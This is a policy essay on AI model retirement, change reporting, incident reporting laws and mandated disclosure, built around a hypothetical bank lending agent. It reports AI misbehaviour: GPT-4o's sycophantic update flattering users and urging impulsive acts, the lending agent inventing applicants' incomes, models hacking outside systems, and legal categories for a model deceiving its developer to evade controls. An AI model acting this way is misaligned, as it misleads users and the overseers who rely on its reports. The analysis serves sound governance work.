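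Anthropic did not promise to act on the preferences or to keep old models available, because the cost of running models rises roughly in line with their number. It kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026 but did not commit to doing so for other models, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

With the saved weights, someone could in principle rerun an old decision, but a bank or regulator has no right to demand it. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights also lasts only as long as the company does, so it offers no protection if Anthropic goes bankrupt. A duty to let authorities test a retired model for a few years would do more to address these problems.

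A system's decisions also remain in effect after it is retired. If a bank retires an AI agent for making too many mistakes, the people the agent wrongly refused still have no loan. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that withdrawn systems go on influencing behaviour and decisions, and proposes a decommissioning protocol that covers incident reviews and people's ability to contest outcomes.

### Why companies seldom name a condition

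None of the three developers' retirement policies specifies how much harm would make the company withdraw a model. As with safety frameworks, companies risk less by leaving this threshold vague.

Choosing a figure is also hard. When the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it cited a demonstrated way around their safeguards. As Perez recounts, Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. They disagreed mainly about how serious a weakness has to be before a model must be withdrawn, and they had no agreed standard to consult. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear process in law.

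Some developers could not keep a promise to withdraw a model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor those copies, update their safeguards or discontinue them, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds no way to roll back every copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The developer of a closed model faces the same problem if someone steals its weights.

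A developer that releases weights should therefore state that it can't recall them. It can still promise to stop distributing the model, to publish warnings, and to fix flaws until a certain date. Deployers can also still withdraw systems built on the weights. If the software firm had built the lending agent on downloaded weights, the bank could still switch the agent off, and an authority could order the bank to do so.

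Although a dangerous model with open weights can't be recalled, the same permanence would help the bank in some ways. No developer could retire the bank's copy, so the bank could depend on the model and rerun Ms Berger's application years later.

### The case for deciding early

The bank can easily give up the agent before launching it. Two years later, the bank has moved its loan officers to other jobs, advertised instant decisions, and promoted the manager who chose the agent. If the error rate then reaches 9%, people with a lot to lose from withdrawing the agent will have to decide whether that rate is too high, and they will probably find reasons to wait another quarter. Partly for this reason, medical researchers often set rules before a trial starts for when to stop it.

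One could object that an early figure is likely to be wrong because the bank knows least about the agent at the beginning. That is a good reason to let the bank revise the figure, provided it publishes the old figure, the new one and its reasons before the next results come in.

More seriously, a fixed trigger could remove an agent that is still better than the alternative. If the agent gets 7% of applications wrong but loan officers would get 10% wrong, retiring it would harm applicants. The trigger should therefore depend on how well the bank would do without the agent, which the bank can measure before buying one.

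### The lending agent's retirement entry

A cautious bank might write this:

> We keep all our systems under review and will retire the lending agent when appropriate. We will give customers reasonable notice.

A usable entry commits the bank to something:

> We expect to use the lending agent until at least 30 June 2027. The developer of its underlying model has said it will not retire the model before then and will give at least 60 days' notice. Our software firm needs about 90 days to move the agent to another model and test it. We will retire the agent earlier if it does worse than our staff did. In 2025, before we had the agent, a second check changed 8% of our officers' decisions on small loans. Every three months, staff now check 450 of the agent's decisions, chosen at random. If they change more than 36 (8%), the head of risk, whose pay does not depend on how much we lend, must retire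 the agent within five working days. They changed 18 in the latest check. The board can overrule this decision only after sending its reasons to our financial supervisor. When we retire the agent, we will announce it on our website and write within two working days to everyone with an application in progress. Staff will decide these applications, usually about 240, within four working days, and none will count as refused. After that, we will accept new applications only as fast as staff can decide them. If we retire the agent because of its mistakes, we will also offer a new decision by a loan officer to everyone it refused in the previous six months. We will keep the agent's logs, and the test runs behind each refusal letter, for three years after its last decision. Once the developer switches off the model, we will not be able to run old applications again.

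The trigger is unlikely to go off by accident, because a check of 450 decisions will almost never find more than 36 mistakes if the agent's true error rate stays at 4%. If the rate rises to 10%, each check has about a 91% chance of setting off the trigger. At 8.5%, the agent could easily pass a check or two, so the supervisor should also look at the trend.

Offering refused applicants a new decision could take a lot of staff time. The agent makes about 18,000 decisions in six months. If it refuses a third of applicants and a fifth of those accept the offer, staff will have 1,200 extra cases, enough to fill their entire capacity for small loans for 20 working days. The bank should estimate this workload before it makes the promise, and perhaps arrange to borrow staff from other departments.

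The entry also shows that the developer's minimum notice is 30 days shorter than the time the software firm needs. Without the agent, staff fall behind by about 80 applications each working day, so over those 30 days roughly 1,700 people would have to wait or borrow elsewhere. The bank could pay the firm to keep a version of the agent ready on another developer's model. That version would make different mistakes, so the bank would need new error figures before using it.

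## Reporting changes and incidents after release

If the software firm moved the lending agent to another developer's model, people would expect new error figures. Smaller changes can also make a disclosure wrong, and they are easier to overlook. The model developer may retrain the model. The software firm may rewrite the agent's instructions, give it a new tool or connect it to a different credit register. The bank may start using the agent for car loans, and its published error rate on personal loans would then be a poor guide to the agent's errors on car loans, even though the software had not changed.

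No authority could read a report on every change, so lawmakers need a test for which changes matter. They have chosen quite different ones.

### When a changed system counts as a new one

Under the EU's AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change to a high-risk system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter the purpose the provider assessed it for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. If another company makes such a change, it becomes the provider.

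If the software firm assessed the agent only for loans of up to 5,000 euros, the bank might unknowingly become the provider of a new high-risk system just by raising that limit.

The CERRE paper discusses similar cases for a hypothetical hiring system. A retailer that starts using the system to judge its own staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis, has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights in a menu the vendor provided, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

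A provider can avoid new conformity assessments by describing future changes broadly, because the need for a new assessment depends largely on which changes the provider foresaw. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no outsider has to approve the description. The bank can at least read it, because Article 13(3)(c), in the European Commission's text, requires the instructions for use to list any changes the provider determined in advance.

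General-purpose models have no such assessment to serve as a baseline, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computation to determine when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. This happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

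A company can work out before it starts whether this test will apply, which is an advantage. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes, because someone can remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the computation the threshold requires.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to publish a new transparency report before or when they deploy a "substantially modified" model, but it does not define that phrase. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to qualify. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't need a framework, so they have no definition to apply. Illinois uses the same phrase and does not define it either, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*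 (2026).

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more demanding about software in medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer must submit a device for review again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

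FDA guidance from December 2024 asks for three things: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. An earlier FDA discussion paper, from 2019, gives a hypothetical example that shows how such a plan works. Software in an intensive care unit analyses patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. With the details that the later guidance asks for, the plan would go roughly like this:

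1. **What may change.** The manufacturer may retrain the software to reduce false alarms and to work equally well for different groups of patients.
2. **Which data it will use.** The plan explains how the manufacturer will collect new patient records, who will label them, and how it will keep test records separate from training records.
3. **How it will test the new version.** The software must give fewer false alarms and detect at least as many real emergencies as before. If it fails, the manufacturer does not release it.
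4. **How the update reaches hospitals.** The plan covers what users will learn about the new version and how the manufacturer will monitor it.
5. **What needs a new submission.** Suppose the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The manufacturer can't advertise this without another review, because the plan covered only detection.

The fifth step makes sense even though the software has become more useful, because a nurse will use a 15-minute warning differently from an alarm, and nobody has reviewed that use.

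The AI Act's provision for pre-determined changes uses a similar idea. The main difference for the lending agent is that the software firm would approve its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The release notes listed improvements in memory and scientific problem-solving, along with "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote.

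*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI released, then withdrew, a version of its model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believed that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The model did well on standard tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

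OpenAI admitted that it had not actively announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list known limitations. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 included test results for flattery.

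Most of the tests above would not have made this update reportable, even if they had all applied at the time. ChatGPT was not a high-risk system in general use, so there was no baseline for applying the EU's substantial modification rule. The Commission's compute threshold is for companies that modify other developers' models, and its guidelines treat a developer's own updates as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI would have had to keep its technical documentation current, but users don't see that documentation.

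California's test probably would not have produced useful disclosure about the change to GPT-4o either. Even if the model had been large enough to count as a frontier model, OpenAI would have decided for itself whether the change was substantial. Safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, which a flattering chatbot is unlikely to cause. A new transparency report would also have repeated most of the old one, since the model's languages and intended uses were the same.

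An FDA-style plan would have been the most likely to catch the update. Such a plan must describe how the manufacturer will retrain the software, so adding a training signal based on users' ratings would have required a new submission unless the plan already included it. A plan based only on test scores would have allowed the update, because the new version passed the tests.

For products such as ChatGPT, a better trigger might be a change in the model's answers to a fixed set of conversations. The developer would run these conversations on every version, and if the answers differed by more than a set amount, it would have to investigate and tell users what changed. With this test, OpenAI could have noticed that its new model had started praising bad business plans, even if it hadn't thought to test for flattery.

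### What counts as an incident, and how fast companies must report it

A system can also do harm without any recent change, and companies report this under separate rules.

| Rule | What counts | Who is told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Usually the market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
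| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model's weights | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
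| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports the New York deadline, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois rules. Signatories of the EU code must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

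Reporting deadlines also differ in when they start. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that investigates slowly gets more time. Illinois's 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which leaves less room for delay. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the 15 days can begin when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the software firm's deadline can run from the day the bank becomes aware, a bank that waits ten days to pass on a complaint leaves the firm five days to report.

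Companies can meet these deadlines before they know all the facts, because the EU accepts an incomplete first report and California lets developers amend theirs. If an EU provider's investigation involves altering the system in a way that could make the causes harder to establish, the provider must tell the authorities first. This rule is useful because engineers can easily destroy evidence while fixing a fault, as OpenAI's staff did when they rebuilt a package store before the Hugging Face attack.

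The lending agent's most likely serious incident is a breach of fundamental rights, such as refusing women more often than men with the same finances, rather than a death or a power grid shutdown. It is doubtful whether the firm has to report such a breach yet. Article 73 applied from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the European Parliament's timeline puts the start of the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring at December 2027.

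SB 53 has two further duties that don't depend on an incident. The first is to send a summary of risks from internal use every three months. A developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the state in writing, whereas in Illinois the agency has to agree to a different schedule. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing would presumably have nothing to send.

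Large developers must also review their safety frameworks every year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. It also seems to let developers release a model under a modified framework before explaining the change. For example, a developer could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March and publish its reasons on 31 March.

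### The first year of incident reporting

California said that the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. Under its whistleblower protections, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts if it damages property, but under its incident reporting rules it counts only if someone is hurt or killed.

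In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November, a set of recommendations for the state included broader incident reporting and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

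The EU's wider definitions have not solved the problem either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The company has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, so a developer could argue that an accident in an internal test is exempt. That argument seems weak once the model has broken into someone else's computers.

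Companies may also be afraid to report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers may find this less reassuring now that California has cited OpenAI's own reports in its lawsuit.

California has not yet published the number of reports it has received. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it will contain only anonymised totals. Researchers will be able to count incidents but may not be able to tell whether one developer was responsible for most of them. Illinois's first such summary is not due until 2029.

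### Too many reports and too few

Suppose an authority supervises 500 high-risk systems and each one changes twice a month. If every change required a notice, the authority would receive 12,000 a year. Reading them at two hours each would take about 15 full-time staff. If one notice in a hundred described a real danger, the staff would have to find those 120 notices among the rest, and tired readers would miss some.

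Incident reports create work for the authorities that receive them. Under Article 73, an authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. California allows some triage, since its emergency office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists triage among the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years. The workload will grow. Crowell & Moring cite forecasts of about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026.

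The harm from reporting too little is harder to notice, because small changes can add up. Suppose a software firm's lending agent has a 3% error rate, and each of ten updates raises it by 0.3 percentage points. A test on 2,000 applications can't reliably distinguish 3% from 3.3%, so the firm could honestly report "no significant change" ten times while the error rate doubled to 6%. The firm should therefore compare each version with the one it originally assessed. If it had to file a new report once the error rate was one percentage point above the original, the fourth update should trigger a report.

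A small change to one system can also cause harm through another system that nobody has updated. In another CERRE example, a hospital uses software to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold after surgery. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. The provider planned the change, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the second program may miss patients who are getting worse.

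The rules also have a gap around trials on real users. Developers often test a new version on a random share of users before deciding whether to release it. If the software firm did this, two applicants with identical finances could get different decisions on the same day. The AI Act has a regulated route for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but CERRE finds no equivalent for other systems or for general-purpose models.

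The sensible compromise is for companies to log every change and send the authority only those that cross a threshold. The authority's staff could then check the log when several complaints trace a problem to the same month. The threshold for reporting incidents should be lower than it is now. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but reports that are usually required only after serious harm can hardly provide early warning.

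### How a model update reaches the bank

Suppose the developer of the agent's underlying model releases an update on 19 October 2026. Like the flattering GPT-4o, the new version is more likely to agree with people. The release note reads "improved tone and document handling". The developer does not have to include test results in the documentation it owes the software firm either.

If the lending agent requests the model by a general name that always points to the newest version, the update takes effect that night without any action by the software firm. The agent begins to accept applicants' excuses for missed payments and approves 73% of small loans, up from 67%. Wrongful refusals fall from 2.5% of decisions to 1%, but wrongful approvals rise from 1.5% to 6%, so the total error rate rises from 4% to 7%. Each week, about 42 people get a loan that the bank should have refused, up from about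 ten.

At an error rate of 7%, the bank's weekly check would find the six mistakes needed to trigger a pause in only about 3% of weeks. Tracking the approval rate would work much better. The agent makes about 700 decisions a week, so chance would rarely move it by more than four points, and a six-point jump would stand out in the first full week.

It is unclear who should have reported the change. The developer may not consider it substantial. The software firm is the provider of the agent, and if the firm did not foresee a new model in its conformity assessment, the loss of accuracy could well amount to a substantial modification. But the firm did not make the change and may not know about it. The bank has nothing to report until it notices the extra approvals.

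The firm can avoid all this by requesting one dated version of the model and testing any replacement first. It runs both versions on the 2,000 applications from its August test. The new version changes 120 decisions, all from refusal to approval, and only 30 match the loan officers' verdicts. So the firm keeps the old version for as long as the developer supports it. The contract should require the firm to send the bank this comparison at least ten working days before any switch.

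### The lending agent's change log

Anyone who has updated a phone app will recognise the vague version:

> Version 3.3 is here! This release includes performance improvements and bug fixes. We update the lending agent regularly to give you the best possible experience.

The software firm and the bank keep a shared change log because each makes changes the other needs to know about. A usable log records what changed, who changed it, how they tested it and what the bank has to do.

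| Date in 2026 | Event | Responsible | Test result | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Version 3.2 replaced version 3.1 | Software firm | 60 of 2,000 applications wrong (3%) | Use the August error figures |
| 19 October | New version of the underlying model released; not adopted | Model developer | 120 of 2,000 decisions changed, 90 for the worse | No change; the developer will not retire the old version before 30 June 2027 |
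| 16 November | Version 3.3 added a payslip check for website applications | Software firm | Made-up incomes fell from 21 to 1 in 400 unreadable payslips. In the August test, 60 applications went to staff and 57 of the other 1,940 were wrong (2.9%) | Expect three or four extra applications for staff each working day |
| 24 November | New filter for hidden instructions in documents | Software firm | Not yet tested | Do not rely on the outside security firm's results, which are for the old filter |
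| 30 November | Incident: the agent had made up an income in 17 of 316 applications with unreadable payslips since 1 September | Found by the bank | Staff decided the nine refusals again and approved four | Write to all nine applicants; honour the eight approvals |
| 30 November | Agent paused for phone-app applications | Bank | None | Staff decide about 28 more applications each working day |

The October entry is useful even though the bank's agent stayed the same. When the developer retires the old version, the bank will already know that the obvious replacement approves too many people and can ask the firm to start looking for another early.

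The 17 made-up incomes would probably not count as a serious incident under Article 73. Wrongly refusing four people a small loan is far from serious harm to health or property, though a lawyer might argue that using invented data about applicants breached their data protection rights. Without the log, the bank's supervisor might never hear of the made-up incomes. The supervisor would probably ask why the agent kept deciding phone-app applications for two weeks after 16 November, even though the firm had already said the new check did not cover them.

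## What companies disclose and whether readers can use it

The bank's supervisor will read the lending agent's change log because its job is to oversee the bank. Few disclosures have such a dependable reader. A disclosure law is useful only if companies don't already share enough voluntarily and readers can use what they get.

### Two counts of what companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general models that other companies build products on. It used 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Two researchers marked each answer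 separately, and companies could dispute the marks.

The companies' average score on the index was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs raised the average, and the other ten companies averaged about 30. Companies disclosed only 15% of what the index asks for on training data properties such as size and languages. They did little better on computing power (26%) and on how people use the model (25%). No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, even though training on test questions makes a model look more capable than it is.

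For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found information for 83% of the 1,350 entries, but 135 of the 240 safety entries were empty. Safety entries made up 18% of the index but about 60% of its blanks. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each.

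Several of the findings match entries in the lending agent's file.

| Entry | Transparency Index (13 developers) | Agent Index (30 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | No close match | 21 have no documented default of telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Known risks | 4 developers tested for risks before release and published the results at release | 25 have no published results from internal safety tests |
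| Safety measures | 8 list their measures; 3 publish how well the measures work | 9 have no documented guardrails |
| Override | No close match | 20 have a documented way to pause or stop; 4 that act autonomously have none |
| Retirement and changes | All 13 publish a change log; at least 6 have no published policy on versions and retirement | No close match |

Companies are much more willing to announce a safety measure than to publish how often it works. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance a year earlier, with plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety.

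Both indices measure what companies publish, not whether it is true. Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the agents, and Wan and colleagues could give a false answer the same point as an accurate one. On some questions, a developer gets the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it. Every question counts equally, so publishing an organisation chart earns as much credit as publishing the results of a risk test. A buyer choosing between two models should look at the individual answers and ignore the total.

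### What companies share when someone asks

In 2023, the first edition of the Transparency Index relied on what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. The 2024 edition asked companies to fill in a report. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions each, and the average score rose to 58. So companies had been holding back facts that they could publish within months once asked specific questions.

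For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies for reports and received seven, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 is weaker evidence of reduced disclosure than it looks, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, made several of the others stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also mentions the new criteria. But some companies clearly did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider.

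After three editions of the index, ten of the 13 companies still scored below 50, although opponents of mandatory disclosure expect buyers to punish companies that withhold information. Their argument is stronger for business customers, since the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 and the other nine averaged 29. All four wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score, but the three other companies that did so averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on the model's risks when they build it into a product.

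In the Agent Index, by contrast, 66% of the safety entries for business agents were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. Makers of business agents may give safety documents to customers privately. They also tend to leave guardrails, and the duty to tell people about the AI, to the customer, which could also explain the gap. In either case, a bank with a good purchasing department might get the information it needs, but someone applying to the bank would not.

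Nearly all this evidence is about voluntary disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect the day after the Agent Index's cut-off. The indices are therefore useful for studying what companies disclose voluntarily, but they can't show whether the new laws have changed anything.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure is a very common but very unsuccessful form of regulation. It works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them well, and people read, understand and use them to make better decisions. Each step often fails. People have little wish to study most of their decisions, and many struggle with the words and numbers. They usually want advice rather than the data a disclosure gives them.

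The amount of material makes this worse, because a single document can be too long to read and even short ones add up. McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website she visited would need about 200 hours a year. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

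Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't think simpler language would make disclosure work, because a complicated matter stays complicated and a short summary leaves out what some readers need. They also think disclosure does harm. Lawmakers favour it because it costs the state little and offends few people, so it can take the place of rules that would work better. This seems to have happened when Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act.

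Much of this argument seems right for general statements that people come across while doing something else. Few people will read a line about AI in a bank's terms and conditions, just as few read software licences. The argument is much weaker for Ms Berger's refusal letter. She wanted the loan, and the one-page letter gives her three specific ways to get it, so she has good reason to read it.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain why some disclosure laws work and others don't. They describe a cycle in which a company publishes a fact, people use it in a decision, and the company notices their choices changing and improves to win them back. The cycle is most likely to run if the information is relevant to a decision people already make, reaches them when they make it, and comes in a form they can compare. The company also has to be able to see why it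 is losing customers.

Under these conditions, the lending agent's error rate is most useful if published before the bank signs a contract, alongside the rates of competing agents. A transparency report on a frontier developer's website is less useful because most of its readers aren't about to make a decision, and each developer chooses its own tests, which makes the results hard to compare.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

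Restaurant grades meet these conditions about as well as any disclosure can. Los Angeles County began issuing them in January 1998. Inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100, but diners rarely saw the scores. Restaurants now had to display a card near the entrance with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. Diners could then compare restaurants without reading a report.

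*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, examined what happened after Los Angeles County required restaurants to post their hygiene grades. Inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. For years, the study was the standard proof that a simple disclosure could make people safer.

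In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho raised doubts about restaurant grading in other cities. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grade cards. In New York, a restaurant's score at one inspection was a poor guide to its score at the next. Disputes over grades also took up time that inspectors could have spent on dangerous kitchens.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader then re-examined the Los Angeles result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and a second set of illness records. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. They also ran the same comparison for neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent effect, so the 20% figure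 is not good evidence that the grades reduced illness.

The criticism is about illness, and diners may still have preferred restaurants with an A. But a disclosure can reach people at the right moment and change where they spend money without achieving its purpose. Letter grades for AI systems would probably have the San Diego problem too. Companies will work towards whatever the grade measures, and an agent with an A for overall accuracy could still do badly with self-employed applicants.

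### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required disclosure about hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to select candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must publish the audit and tell candidates about the tools.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

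The figures don't show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its own hiring. An employer with nothing on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have an audit and be hiding it. *Null Compliance* lists seven explanations of this kind. Its title is the researchers' term for the result that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

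In the audits that employers did publish, nearly all the ratios were above 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Auditors calculate the ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, so a tool that passes 50% of men and 40% of women has a ratio of 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them. At $1,500 a day, failing to publish for a year would cost at most $547,500 for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

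In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received two complaints in two years.

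There were only two complaints, more likely because candidates didn't know there was anything to complain about, or how to do it, than because few had a problem. Timko and Schmidt describe in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* how the auditors' own test calls went wrong. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.) The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. According to the comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. A complaint system can't do much about that, because it relies on candidates to report tools that employers haven't told them about.

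Because so few disclosures reached readers, the law is an imperfect test of whether readers can use them. The little evidence there is looks discouraging. Consumer Reports took part in the 2024 research, and its *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find the notices and audits or use them. Even a candidate who found an audit could realistically act on it only by not applying, and she would have nothing to compare it with because no law makes employers publish how biased their human recruiters are.

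Lawmakers could easily fix the scope problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to answer the question, even if the answer is no. Anyone could then see that an employer with no statement had breached the rule, and an employer that wrongly answered no would have made a false statement. Colorado's new law may need the same fix. A company that decides its software does not materially influence decisions will send no notice, so outsiders will not be able to tell it apart from a company with no such software.

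### How people react when they learn about AI

Readers who do notice a disclosure may trust the person who made it less, which lawmakers did not intend. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which people judged professors, managers, designers and others who did or did not disclose that they had used AI. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor who admitted using AI for grading about 16% less, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed AI use about 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly or when people were told it was compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and larger when someone else exposed the use of AI.

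Most of these people were rating imaginary situations, but an earlier field experiment measured what customers did. For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues had a financial company phone more than 6,200 customers to offer a loan renewal, using a chatbot for some calls and salespeople for others. The chatbot sold as well as the company's proficient staff when it did not say it was a chatbot. When it said so at the start, sales fell by almost 80%, and customers were curt with it and thought the same chatbot less knowledgeable. Sales fell less when the disclosure came later, but the EU's AI Act requires notice at the start.

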